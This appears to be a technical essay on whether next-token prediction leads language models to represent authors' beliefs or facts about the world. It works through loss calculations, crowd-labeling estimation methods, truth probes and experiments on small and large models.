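# Whether Next-Token Prediction Rewards Modeling Authors' Beliefs or Modeling the World

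## What a text predictor is trained to do

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Developers train one by next-token prediction. They take a very large collection of writing, most of it by people, and adjust the program until it gives high probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) given the tokens before it. What people write depends on what they believe, and people are often but not always right. A program that predicts their writing well could therefore be modeling their beliefs, the world those beliefs are about, or both.

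Suppose someone on a health forum asks, "Do antibiotics kill viruses?" and the program has to predict the first word of the reply. A predictor that goes by the facts puts nearly all its probability on "No", while one that goes by what the writer might believe leaves a good deal on "Yes". If the same question appeared in a medical textbook, both would strongly favor "No". The misconception is common. According to the EU's disease-control agency, ECDC, only 36% of Europeans answered this question correctly in a 2009 survey, 40% in 2013 and 43% in 2016, and Euronews (2023) reported 50% for a later round.

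### Loss and frequency

Models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025) gives the example of the name DEEPSEEK, which a model may receive as the four tokens D, EEP, SEE and K. At each position in the training text, the model takes the prefix, which is the text before that position, and outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. If it gave probability p to the token that actually came next, the loss is −log₂ p bits. A probability of one half gives a loss of 1 bit, one in a hundred gives 6.6 bits, and certainty in the right token gives zero. Training lowers the average loss over the whole corpus. A language model that has had only this training is called a base model. Developers turn it into a chatbot in a separate stage, post-training, by rewarding the answers they prefer.

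An example with invented numbers shows what a predictor must do to achieve low loss. Suppose that 60% of replies to the antibiotics question on health forums begin with "Yes" and 40% with "No", that in textbooks 2% begin with "Yes" and 98% with "No", and that the question appears equally often in both parts of the corpus. The table compares three predictors.

| Predictor | Probability of "Yes", forum / textbook | Loss on forum (bits) | Loss on textbook (bits) | Average |
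|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident in the fact everywhere | 0.01 / 0.01 | 3.99 | 0.15 | 2.07 |
| Same mixed answer everywhere | 0.31 / 0.31 | 1.23 | 0.56 | 0.89 |
| Matches each source | 0.60 / 0.02 | 0.97 | 0.14 | 0.56 |

The predictor that is always right about antibiotics does worst, because its loss averages almost 4 bits per forum reply. No other choice of probabilities has a lower expected loss than the bottom row. On the forum, a predictor that gives "Yes" the probability q has an expected loss of −0.6 log₂ q − 0.4 log₂(1 − q), and setting the derivative to zero gives q = 0.6. The same holds for any number of tokens, because expected loss equals the entropy of the text plus a penalty (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) that is zero only when the predicted probabilities equal the real ones.

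Telling the two sources apart lowered the loss by a third of a bit per question, and this calculation used no facts about viruses. So even in a toy case, information about who is writing lowers the loss, while information about the world does so only to the extent that the world is reflected in what people write.

Kalai and colleagues describe the goal of this training as density estimation, which means fitting a probability distribution to data, and they distinguish it from truthfulness. A model that responds "I don't know" to everything never states a falsehood, but it is terrible at predicting text. They also prove that predicting text well leads to errors even when the training text contains none. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can only learn them one by one. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text occur exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to get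 at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The share of facts that occur once estimates how many the text left out, and a model that imitates how people write about birthdays will give dates for those too. Real training text also contains many mistakes, which base models copy.

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, ran a controlled version of the forum example, training small networks from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared exactly twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that only matched frequencies would give the correct solution half of the total probability it assigned to the correct solution and all possible wrong ones. When the wrong solutions all followed one consistent false rule, the networks came close to that, giving the correct solution between 43.5% and 48.8%. They fell short of half because the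 false solutions were slightly shorter. When the errors were random, the largest of the four networks (86 million parameters) gave the correct solution 59%, while the smaller ones showed no preference for it.

The 59% must come from how a finite network learns, because the loss is lowest at 50%. Krestnikov tried twice to trace it to data compression, and both attempts failed. The result for consistent errors also has an exception, since networks trained on one other corpus with a single false rule did favor the correct answer, for unknown reasons. The networks were also tiny and the text was artificial. Still, the experiment supports the arithmetic above. When a falsehood is as common and as regular as the truth, next-token training mostly favors neither.

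### From the world to the text

Between the world and a forum reply there are several steps. The world is in some state. A person observes a part of it, forms beliefs, wants something, decides what to communicate, and writes. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, formalizes most of this with the belief-desire-intention model, a philosophical account of how people act. Agents with beliefs B and desires D come from some population, their beliefs and desires lead to a communicative intention I, and the intention leads to an utterance U:

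(B, D) ~ p_agent(B, D)

I ~ p_intention(I | B, D)

U ~ p_utterance(U | I)

A training corpus contains only a large sample of U. B, D and I are latent variables, meaning they help explain the text but are not written in it. The state of the world does not appear in the three formulas. It comes in earlier, through the observations that gave the agents their beliefs. The dispute is over how much of this causal chain a predictor benefits from modeling.

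A forum user with a cold takes antibiotics and feels better within the week. The user concludes that the pills killed the virus, but colds pass without antibiotics, which do not kill viruses. When someone asks whether antibiotics kill viruses, the user tries to help by writing "Yes". A claim is divergent when the author's belief, or what the author writes, differs from the fact. The forum user's claim is divergent because the belief is wrong. A seller of antibiotics who knows better and writes "Yes" anyway also makes a divergent claim, because the text contradicts the seller's correct belief. A predictor receives the same word in both cases, but the two authors will go on to write different things.

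The chain is a simplification, as Andreas acknowledges. Some text, such as a temperature log or a program's output, comes from automated processes with no intention behind it, and the path from the world to that text does not go through anyone's beliefs.

Ordinary training data does not mark which link of the chain a sentence reflects. "Antibiotics kill viruses" is the same string of tokens whether it reports a laboratory finding or a rumor. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose to add that mark by rewriting the data before training. Most sources would take the form "someone claimed x", with the author and date attached. The plain form "x" would be kept for measurements, executed computations, proofs, and hypotheses whose truth the model must estimate. They specify what the rewriting should achieve but do not yet have a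 finished algorithm for it. Their proposal assumes that imitating human text and estimating what is true are separate tasks, and that a developer who wants the second should train for it explicitly.

### What a model represents and what it answers

People who argue over whether language models "know the truth" are often asking different questions. One is what the loss rewards. We can answer that from mathematics and knowledge of the corpus, without examining a trained model. Another is what a particular trained model represents internally. A model may fall short of what the loss rewards, or learn habits that don't affect the loss, as with Krestnikov's 59%. A third question is what the model outputs when asked something, which depends on both the prefix and post-training. On TruthfulQA, a test built from common misconceptions, a prefix that introduces a careful expert leads to more true answers.

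*Inside-Out* (2025) gives fairly direct evidence that language models can encode more knowledge than they express. It scored answers using three models' internal activations, and separately using what the models express outwardly. The internal scores were better at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones for every model, by an average of 40% in relative terms. A wrong answer is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the right one. Correct answers can mislead too, since a model may get the antibiotics question right only because the prefix resembled a textbook.

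The distinction has practical consequences if models come to hold information that people lack. Today researchers can check most of what they extract from a model against what people already know, but they could not check such information this way. If the model holds only a record of human opinion, even a perfect extraction method will return human opinion, including its mistakes. If it also holds a record of what is true, researchers must still identify the right record, which is difficult because the two will agree on nearly every question that people can check.

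Researchers usually read a model's internals with a probe, a small classifier trained to recover a label from the model's activations, which are the numbers it computes at every layer as it processes text. To build one, they freeze the model, collect its activations on many examples with known labels, and train the classifier on them. Andreas (2024), in *Language Models as World Models*, explains that the classifier has to be very simple, typically a weighted sum of the activations, because a powerful one could learn to compute the label itself, and its success would be weak evidence about the language model. If a weighted sum is enough, the activations already contained the information in nearly readable form.

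*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers led by Bürger fed true and false statements to Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta, and trained a linear classifier on the activations of its twelfth layer. The classifier distinguished true from false with 94% accuracy on new statements.

It is harder to say what such a probe has found. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Levinstein and Herrmann found that earlier truth probes failed on negated sentences, and cites Marks and Tegmark's concern that the probes may detect features that merely correlate with truth in their training examples. The most relevant of these features here is whether a statement is widely believed. If most people accept the researchers' true statements and reject their false ones, then the labels for "true" and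 "widely believed" are identical, and high accuracy cannot show which of the two the probe detects. Distinguishing them requires statements that are true but widely rejected, or false but widely accepted.

### Language models as models of agents

Andreas's 2022 paper is an early and explicit statement of what one can call the author-model view. It claims that language models, while predicting the next word, sometimes infer approximate and partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever wrote the preceding text. It also claims that these representations influence what the model generates, much as a person's beliefs and intentions influence what they write.

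The paper illustrates both with a toy encyclopedia. One third of its authors believe a set of propositions A, one third believe a different set B, and one third (the O-type authors) believe everything in both sets, contradictions included. Each article lists ten propositions that its single author believes. Andreas trained a small recurrent network on 10,000 such articles, with no author labels. The articles that the network then generated split almost evenly among the three types. A linear probe on the network's state at the fifth token identified the type of author with 98% accuracy. If each token is one proposition and the two sets are of equal size with no overlap, that is about the highest accuracy possible, because one O-type author in sixteen will by chance have drawn all five propositions from the same set. When Andreas started the network from the average internal state for A-type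 articles, 89% of what it generated was A-type, which is the evidence that the representation affects what the network generates.

In the toy world, whether A or B is true has no effect on how the encyclopedia is produced. Representing the facts therefore could not have improved the network's predictions, and the experiment doesn't test whether the network would have represented them if doing so had helped. It does show that a network can learn authors' beliefs from unlabeled text, even when the corpus is full of contradictions. Andreas concludes that if a corpus's authors hold incompatible beliefs, there is no reason to expect the model as a whole to encode a belief of its own about any proposition. Beliefs would exist only for the particular author it is simulating at the moment. He is careful about how far real models fit this picture, and notes that the experiments he reviews show narrow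 aspects of belief and intention.

The view is still current. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) treats base models as mixtures of the people who wrote their training text. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) argues that this is to be expected because a speaker's traits and values persist from one document to the next, so inferring them makes the text easier to predict. It only hypothesizes that models actually learn to simulate such speakers. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, extend the view to chatbots. On their account, post-training selects and refines one character from the many that the base model can simulate.

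None of this rules out a model of the world. Marks and colleagues say that strong prediction takes factual knowledge and common-sense physics, and that continuing a worked solution to 347 × 28 requires understanding multiplication, whoever is writing. In a 2024 talk, Andreas described generating a story as inferring the state of the world from the text so far, running that state forward, and putting the result into words. The probes he reported could recover the contents of beakers from descriptions of someone pouring and mixing liquids with about 75% accuracy, against 63% for a baseline that assumed nothing ever changed. But in those experiments the text itself determines what is in each beaker, so no author is mistaken about it. A model could track such situations perfectly and still contain no information about antibiotics beyond what people say about them.

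## What an ideal predictor must represent

An ideal predictor gives every next token its exact probability, given the prefix and everything that the training text allows it to infer. It has no direct access to the author's mind or to the world, so it has to average over the possibilities. Write w for a possible state of the world and a for a possible state of the author, meaning the author's beliefs, desires and intentions. The probability of the next token is then

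P(next | prefix) = Σ_w Σ_a P(w, a | prefix) × P(next | w, a, prefix)

The first factor is the weight on one combination of world and author. The second is the probability that such an author, in such a world, writes the token in question. Bayes' rule gives the weights:

P(w, a | prefix) ∝ P(w) × P(a | w) × P(prefix | w, a)

A combination gets a high weight if it was plausible before seeing the prefix and it makes the prefix likely. The rest of the training text determines how plausible it was beforehand. The formula adds a step, P(a | w), to the front of Andreas's chain from belief to utterance. This step describes how the world shapes what people believe.

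A single word can change the probabilities an ideal predictor assigns to possible authors and possible worlds by very different amounts. Andreas imagines a text that begins "The best evidence that rutabagas are" and continues with "sentient". Before that word, authors who believe rutabagas are sentient get almost no probability. After it, they get most of the probability, and a good prediction depends on what else they are likely to believe. The probability that rutabagas are sentient should barely change, because a few people would write such sentences whether or not it were true.

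### When the fact adds nothing

Suppose the world affects the text only through the author's mind. The forum user who thinks antibiotics kill viruses then writes "Yes" with the same probability whether the belief is right or wrong. In symbols, P(next | w, a, prefix) = P(next | a, prefix), so w drops out of the second factor.

In such a case, philosophers say that the author's state screens off the fact from the text. The term comes from Hans Reichenbach, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) illustrates it with a barometer. A falling barometer often precedes a storm because a drop in air pressure causes both. Someone who knows the pressure has dropped learns nothing more about the storm from the barometer. The author's mind lies between the fact and the text rather than causing both, but screening off works the same way.

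Information theory turns this into a limit on how much the fact can be worth. The mutual information I(X; Y) is the average number of bits by which knowing X reduces the uncertainty about Y, or the reverse, since the two are equal. If X affects Z only through Y, the data-processing inequality states that I(X; Y) ≥ I(X; Z), so information about the starting point cannot grow along the chain. Tulsiani (2025), in *Information and Coding Theory*, proves this and notes that the chain has the same property when read backwards. For a fact F, an author's state A and a next token T, all given the prefix, the backward reading yields

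I(T; F) ≤ I(T; A)

The size of the gap follows from splitting the information that A and F jointly carry about T in two ways:

I(T; A) + I(T; F | A) = I(T; F) + I(T; A | F)

If the author's state screens off the fact from the next token, a predictor that knew that state completely would gain nothing from also knowing the fact. The author's state then carries all the information the fact carries about the next token, plus information the fact doesn't provide, such as what mistakes and motives the author has. The argument does not cover text produced without a mind, such as an automatic temperature log.

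### Why the fact still lowers the loss

A predictor cannot observe authors' beliefs directly, so it must infer them from text. Often the best clue to what a person believes is whatever caused the belief, and the world is a common cause of many authors' beliefs. For example, two people who have never met will both write that the Seine runs through Paris, because the same river caused both beliefs.

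The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses an example of Reichenbach's that shows how much knowing a common cause can help prediction. The two lead actors of a theater troupe usually eat together, and their food is tainted 10% of the time. Each actor falls ill with probability 0.8 after tainted food and 0.1 otherwise, so each is ill on 17% of nights. Both are ill on 7.3% of nights, compared with 2.9% if their illnesses were unrelated. Someone predicting whether the leading man is ill should therefore raise the probability from 17% to 43% on learning that the leading lady is ill, and to 80% on learning that the food was tainted. Predicting a stranger's belief from the facts works the same way.

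In a case closer to text, authors answer questions that each have two possible answers, equally likely to be correct. The authors write what they believe, are right 80% of the time, and make their mistakes independently.

Suppose a question appears thousands of times in the training text, and 80% of the answers are "Yes". A model can memorize that frequency, which gives it a loss of −0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2, or 0.72 bits per answer. Learning that "Yes" is also the correct answer would not change its prediction or reduce this loss.

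A model cannot have memorized the split of answers to a new question. If it cannot work out the answer, it has to give each option 50%, and its average loss is 1 bit. If it can, it gives the correct option 80%, and its average loss is 0.72 bits, a reduction of 0.28. This set-up is a binary symmetric channel, which flips each bit with a fixed probability. When that probability is 20%, the copy can provide at most 0.28 bits of information about the original.

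The saving depends heavily on how reliable the authors are:

| Share of authors who are right | Loss when the model can work out the answer (bits) | Saving over guessing (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 60% | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| 80% | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| 95% | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| 99% | 0.08 | 0.92 |

These figures assume that the model also correctly estimates how often the authors are right. If it assigns 99% probability to the correct answer when only 80% of authors are right, its loss is 1.34 bits, which is worse than guessing. Being able to answer questions lowers the loss only if the model also has some idea of how often people get them wrong.

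Conversely, a model of authors improves predictions on new questions only when combined with a model of the world. Suppose that half of the authors are specialists who are right 95% of the time and the other half are right 65% of the time, so that the average is still 80%. On a new question, a model that can tell the two groups apart but cannot work out the answer still has an expected loss of 1 bit, because it has no reason to favor either answer. The loss is 0.72 bits if it can work out the answer but cannot tell the groups apart, and 0.61 bits if it can do both. Telling forum from textbook helped with the antibiotics question only because that question had come up often enough for the model to learn how each source usually answers it.

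If the prefix already contains other people's answers to the question, a predictor can count them, which is simpler than working out the truth. After a single "Yes", the next author writes "Yes" with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, for a loss of 0.90 bits. After three answers of "Yes" and none of "No", the loss falls to 0.74 bits. Working out the truth therefore reduces the loss by the full 0.28 bits only when the prefix contains no earlier answers.

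### The economy argument

An ideal predictor has unlimited room to store what it learns. A real model has a fixed number of parameters, which is a second reason to expect it to model the world. Authors live in the same world and agree about most of it, so storing one description of that world plus each author's deviations from it takes less space than storing every author's beliefs separately.

If 1,000 authors each answer 1,000 of the two-answer questions, again with 80% right, storing every answer separately takes a million bits. An answer key takes 1,000 bits, and given the key, each author's answer takes 0.72 bits, for a total of about 723,000. Using a key takes fewer bits than storing the answers separately once there are at least four authors. The key may also be compressible, because facts tend to follow from one another; someone who can multiply, for example, doesn't need to store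 a table of products.

But the calculation works for any answer key that most authors agree with. In this example the majority of 1,000 authors will almost always be right, so the majority's key is the same as the correct key. If a misconception has led 80% of authors to a wrong answer, the shortest record puts that answer in the key and lists the authors who answered correctly as deviations. Falsehoods aren't necessarily harder to compress, since a misconception can also follow from a simple rule. When Krestnikov's wrong solutions all followed one false rule, his networks mostly failed to prefer the correct ones. The economy argument is therefore a good reason to expect a shared reference point, but it gives weaker support for expecting that point to be the truth.

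Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, tested what a small network represents when authors in its training data disagree. They trained a four-layer transformer on arithmetic equations, each labeled with the author who produced it. Every operator had one interpretation designated as true and another designated as false. For example, an operator might truly mean addition, while some authors mostly treated it as subtraction. The researchers then trained probes to recover each answer from the network's activations just before it produced its own. The probes recovered the true answer in 92% to 100% of cases and the false answer in 79% to 96%, whichever kind of author the equation came from. Control probes for the answer to an unrelated operation were right in at most 48% of cases.

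Joshi and colleagues conclude that the network computes both answers and picks one according to the author. This is economical because a rule computed once can serve every author who uses it. But the economy argument describes a different arrangement, with a single representation of the world plus a list of deviations from it. The probes found both answers but no evidence that the network treated either as the real one. The experiment also made the true and false answers equally easy to compute, as Joshi and colleagues point out, so it could not have detected an advantage that truth gains from being simpler.

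### Recovering the truth from people who disagree

Statisticians have worked on a version of this problem for decades. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, started from medical records, where the entries contain errors and nobody has the true answers to check them against. Their method estimates how often each observer errs even so. If M observers give the answers k₁ to k_M, and y is the unknown true answer, the model is

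P(k₁, …, k_M) = Σ_y P(y) × P₁(k₁ | y) × … × P_M(k_M | y)

This is a small version of the mixture formula, in which a single unknown answer stands for the world and a table of error rates stands for each author. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) calls the table a confusion matrix; its entries give the probability of each response for each true answer.

The fitting procedure starts from a guess at the true answers, such as the majority vote, and estimates each observer's error rates as if the guess were right. It then uses those error rates to revise the guess, giving more weight to observers who seem accurate, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. This weighting can overturn a majority. If the two answers are equally likely beforehand, one observer who is right 95% of the time outweighs four who disagree and are each right 65% of the time.

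The method works well in favorable conditions. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) tested it in a simulation with three annotators whose error rates depended on the true category. Without seeing any correct labels, the method recovered 88.1% of them, compared with 79.4% for majority vote. This gives some support to the idea that a text predictor could find the truth behind conflicting claims.

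The data alone cannot determine which of the method's solutions is true. If "true" and "false" are swapped throughout a solution, observers who were right 80% of the time become wrong 80% of the time, and the model fits the data exactly as well. Choosing between the two solutions requires outside information, usually the assumption that most observers do better than chance.

A more serious problem is the assumption that makes the formula a simple product: given the true answer, one observer's response provides no information about another's. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls this the model's key assumption. Observers who share a textbook or a rumor violate it, and the method then counts their agreement as accuracy. Torrance (1994) found that models of this type underestimate the error rates of observers whose errors depend on each other. The models also overestimate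 the error rates of any independent observers in the group. The method therefore recovers the consensus as its hidden variable and rates a lone dissenter who is right as unreliable.

According to *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, wrongly assuming independence biases the estimates but is still much better than treating a single imperfect test as the truth. When observers' errors are correlated, though, adding more observers may help very little. When nine language models served as judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the average correlation between their errors was 0.39, and they provided about as much evidence as 2.2 independent judges. The usual formula for the equivalent number of independent judges is n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation. The result never exceeds 1/ρ, so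 at a correlation of 0.39, any number of judges would provide less evidence than three independent ones.

The known remedies require information from outside the votes. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* notes that an analyst must know which tests share errors to correct for them, ideally by understanding how the tests work. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find the shared mistakes. *JABER* (2026) continues to consider both correctness and shared bias as explanations for an agreement while new judgments come in. Next-token training does not provide a list of trusted examples. A model might find substitutes in the text, such as measurements or predictions that came true, but it would have to learn on its own that they deserve more trust.

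Shared errors also change what the ideal predictor should work out. Suppose that on one new question in ten, a common misconception leads 80% of authors to the wrong answer, while on the other nine, 80% are right. A model that can always find the truth, but cannot tell which questions attract the misconception, should assign the correct answer a probability of 74%, for an average loss of 0.83 bits. A model that can work out what most authors would conclude has an average loss of 0.72 bits, even if it cannot tell when most authors are wrong. The first model can match that loss only by learning which questions attract the misconception.

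### What a theorem says about learned representations

None of this establishes what next-token training puts inside a model. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, offer a mathematical result on that question, which they presented at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. They assume that hidden concepts c generate both the prefix x and the next token y, so that

P(y | x) = Σ_c P(y | c) × P(c | x)

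This is the mixture formula again, with c in place of authors and worlds. A language model computes the same probability in another way. It turns the prefix into a list of numbers f(x), combines that list with a stored list for each token to get a score, and converts the scores into probabilities. The proof sets the two expressions equal, takes logarithms and compares tokens in pairs, which leaves a system of linear equations for f(x). Under the theorem's conditions the solution is approximately

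f(x) ≈ A [log P(c = cᵢ | x)]ᵢ + b

Here cᵢ runs over all possible combinations of concept values, while the matrix A and the vector b are the same for every prefix. The model's final representation is a weighted sum of the log-probabilities that an ideal reader would assign to each combination. If this is right, it helps explain why linear probes can read so many concepts from a model's activations. *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) uses the same relationship to extract concepts.

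Liu and colleagues tested a consequence of the theorem on Pythia, Llama and DeepSeek models, using 27 sets of word pairs that differ in one concept, as "man" and "woman" differ in gender. The direction separating each pair matched the classifier for that concept and mostly did not match the classifiers for the other concepts, as the theorem implies. The tests covered only the meanings of words, so they don't show whether the same holds for the truth of claims.

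The theorem's conditions are demanding. Training must make the model's probabilities exactly equal the real ones. The stored lists for different tokens must differ in enough independent directions for the equations to have a solution, though this condition is easy to meet. Swapping one of the tokens used in the proof for another must only slightly change which concepts are likely. The prefix and the next token together must also almost determine the concepts. The probability that the best guess about the concepts from that text is wrong is ε, and the approximation becomes reliable as ε approaches zero.

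For divergent claims, ε can be far from zero. In the 80% example, someone who has read one author's answer to a new question can be only 80% sure of the fact, so ε is at least 0.2 if the fact is among the concepts. The author's belief may be just as hard to determine, because the mistaken forum user and the dishonest seller of antibiotics both write "Yes". Liu and colleagues mention that a speaker's intent may leave no visible trace in a sentence.

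The theorem in *I Predict Therefore I Am* does not guarantee that every concept can be read separately from the model's representation. The conference's listing describes the linear transformation as invertible, but the paper's text claims only that it is linear. Twenty yes-or-no concepts already have more than a million combinations, while a typical model's representation has only thousands of numbers. In general, no one can undo a transformation that compresses a million numbers into a few thousand.

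The theorem takes the concepts as given, which is its most important feature for the dispute over beliefs and facts. It requires c to contain whatever links the prefix to the next token. If all text passes through its author's mind, a complete description of the author is enough to meet that requirement, because once the author's state is known, the facts add nothing that helps predict the next token. The theorem then applies equally to a model whose concepts are all about people and to one whose concepts also include the world those people describe.

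## How a sense of truth can arise from authors who are consistently right or wrong

Someone who writes that the moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most people to also write that the Earth is flat. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) generalizes this into the truth co-occurrence hypothesis, which holds that true statements tend to appear alongside other true statements, and false ones alongside other false ones. If this is right, a predictor can use the early claims in a text to estimate whether later ones will be true.

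When authors are consistently right or wrong, next-token training can reward a model for representing truth, even if the world affects text only through what authors think. An author's tendency to be right is a property of the author, but a model that has only the text can discover it by comparing what the author wrote with the correct answer, or at least with the answer the model has stored as correct.

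### What one hidden variable can save

Ravfogel and colleagues work out the benefit for a very simple kind of text. Each text consists of a subject x ("the capital of France"), an attribute y for it ("Paris"), a second subject x′, and an attribute y′ for it. Every subject has one correct attribute, g(x). A hidden variable T determines whether the text is truthful. With probability ρ, the text is truthful and both attributes are correct. Otherwise, both are random draws from a set of |A| attributes.

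Consider a predictor that knows every correct attribute but ignores T. When it reaches the last token, it should give the correct attribute g(x′) a probability of ρ + (1 − ρ)/|A|, and each wrong one (1 − ρ)/|A|. A predictor that also knows T has a loss of zero on truthful texts and log₂|A| bits on the others, for an average of (1 − ρ) log₂|A|. As the number of attributes grows, the difference between the two losses approaches

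H₂(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

This is the binary entropy of ρ, the uncertainty about whether a text is truthful before reading any of it. The saving can never be larger, because it equals the mutual information between T and y′, which can't exceed the initial uncertainty about T. With few attributes the saving is smaller, because a random answer is sometimes right and then doesn't reveal that the text is unreliable.

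If half of all texts are truthful, knowing T saves up to 1 bit per claim. The maximum saving falls to 0.72 bits if 80% are truthful, 0.08 bits at 99%, and zero at 100%, because T is then the same for every text. In a longer text, the saving would be available at every claim after the first.

In the earlier example of authors who are right 80% of the time, the same 0.72 bits remained even for a model that could work out the answer, because the authors made their mistakes independently. Here each author is either consistently right or consistently wrong, so a predictor that knows the facts can use an author's first claim to predict whether the second will be true.

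### A network that learns to use it

Ravfogel and colleagues built a one-layer transformer to see whether training would produce such a variable. A transformer computes a vector (a list of numbers) at each token, and its attention mechanism mixes in information from earlier tokens. Normalization then rescales the vector to a standard length. In the simplest version, attention gives all earlier tokens equal weight, and training adjusts only one matrix, which determines what each token contributes to the mix.

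After training, a subject contributes its correct attribute minus itself, and an attribute contributes the subject it belongs to minus itself:

x → β₁ g(x) − α₁ x

y → α₂ g⁻¹(y) − β₂ y

Here g⁻¹(y) is the subject whose correct attribute is y, and the four coefficients are positive. For "The capital of France is Paris", the subject contributes "Paris minus France" and the attribute contributes "France minus Paris", so the two largely cancel. If the text has "Rome" instead, the attribute contributes "Italy minus Rome" and nothing cancels. The combined vector is therefore shorter for a true pair than for a false one:

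length²(true) = length²(false) − 2α₁α₂ − 2β₁β₂

Normalization turns this difference in length into a difference in confidence. After a true pair, the vector is shorter, so normalization scales it up more and the correct attribute of the second subject gets a high probability. After a false pair, the probabilities are flatter, and the correct attributes of the first and second subjects tie for the highest score. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that in this network a weighted sum of the numbers at the first attribute can separate true from false after normalization but not before.

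They then trained a version in which every part could change, on 512 subjects and 512 attributes, with 99% of texts truthful. Within about 1,000 batches of training examples, the network had memorized the facts and gave the correct attribute a probability near 1 in both truthful and false texts. A linear probe could not distinguish truthful from false texts using the network's state until about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million examples. At about the same time, the network began giving the correct attribute a lower probability when the first claim had been false.

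The second phase may come so long after the first because it reduces the loss much less. Guessing at random among 512 attributes gives a loss of 9 bits on the last token. Memorizing the facts reduces this to 0.17 bits, and inferring T removes only another 0.08. Raising the share of truthful texts delayed the second phase further, but it still occurred when 99.9% of the texts were truthful.

When trained only on truthful texts, the fully trainable network never learned to separate true from false, but the simplest version did, even though representing T could not have lowered its loss. The separation in the simplest version comes from how it stores facts. A truth representation in a trained model therefore doesn't prove that the loss rewarded it.

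Ravfogel and colleagues trained small transformers with two to nine layers on sentences from CounterFact, a collection of simple factual claims, and the models went through the same phases. The researchers again made the text fit the hypothesis by pairing true sentences with true ones and false sentences with false ones.

### Signs of it in larger models

Developers of large language models do not arrange their training text this way. Ravfogel and colleagues examined whether such models still react to false context by testing Llama-3-8B on 128 prompts about which languages people speak. Each prompt stopped just before the answer and followed sentences that were either all true or all false. After two false sentences, the loss on the correct answer was 1.52 nats higher than after two true ones, so its probability was 4.55 times lower.

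A linear classifier could separate true from false sentences with over 95% accuracy in the middle and late layers. The researchers calculated the average difference between the model's activations for true and false sentences, and added three times that difference to the layer 11 activations. The probability of the correct answer then tended to rise, even after false sentences. This is evidence that the model uses information about whether sentences are true, and does not merely contain it.

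However, all the sentences in each prompt were about the same relation. A model that had detected only that the languages attributed to people in the prompt were wrong would behave the same way, without representing the author as generally unreliable. A prompt with false claims about languages followed by a question about another subject, such as chemistry, would better distinguish these two explanations.

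Ravfogel and colleagues also looked for the two phases in Pythia-6.9B, an open model that the research group EleutherAI released with copies saved throughout training. They measured how often the model completed a factual sentence correctly, and how well a probe could tell whether the preceding statements were true. The probe's score is the chance that it ranks a random context of true statements above a random context of false ones, so guessing would score 0.5.

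| Training step | Facts completed correctly | Probe score |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.47 |
| 5,000 | 43.5% | 0.65 |
| 20,000 | 65.5% | 0.75 |
| 80,000 | 82.2% | 0.80 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.83 |

The two measures rise together for most of training, so the phases are much less distinct than in the small network. As in that network, though, false context made the model less certain of the last word, and this effect kept growing after memorization had leveled off. The researchers suggest that the phases overlap because a real model is continually exposed to new facts. They found no evidence that normalization produces the separation in Pythia, and they describe their mechanism as one of several possible ones.

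More recent work also suggests that a single true-or-false variable is too simple. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* that the direction separating true from false differs between layers. It appears in earlier layers for factual questions than for reasoning problems, and instructing the model to judge correctness changes the direction. According to *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), models contain some truth directions that work across many domains and others that work in only one. Probes trained in one domain transferred well to most others but failed on sycophantic lying, in which a speaker tells people what they want to hear. The domain-specific directions were also more effective for changing what a model writes. These results fit a predictor that tracks several kinds of reliability, as one would expect if authors can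 be right about chemistry and wrong about history.

### Whether false claims cluster in real text

The mechanism lowers the loss only if false claims cluster. Ravfogel and colleagues looked for evidence of this in MAVEN-FACT, a collection of articles in which annotators have labeled each mention of an event. They kept the 71,274 mentions labeled "certain-true" or "certain-false", of which 2.09% were certain-false. If these were scattered at random, two mentions from the same article would both be certain-false 0.044% of the time. The actual figure is 0.09%, about twice as high, and the difference is far too large to be a coincidence.

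Twice as often as chance sounds like a lot, but it is worth very little to a predictor. The two percentages are enough to fill in the probabilities for a pair of mentions:

| | Second certain-false | Second certain-true |
|---|---|---|
| First certain-false | 0.0009 | 0.0200 |
| First certain-true | 0.0200 | 0.9591 |

The mutual information between the two mentions is the sum, over the four cells, of each probability times the logarithm of its ratio to the probability expected if the mentions were independent. This is about 0.0003 bits. The maximum is the binary entropy of 2.09%, or about 0.15 bits, so one mention provides about a five-hundredth of the information needed to determine the other. The fraction is small because, although a certain-false mention doubles the probability that the other is certain-false, that probability remains very small, and most certain-false mentions still occur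 next to certain-true ones.

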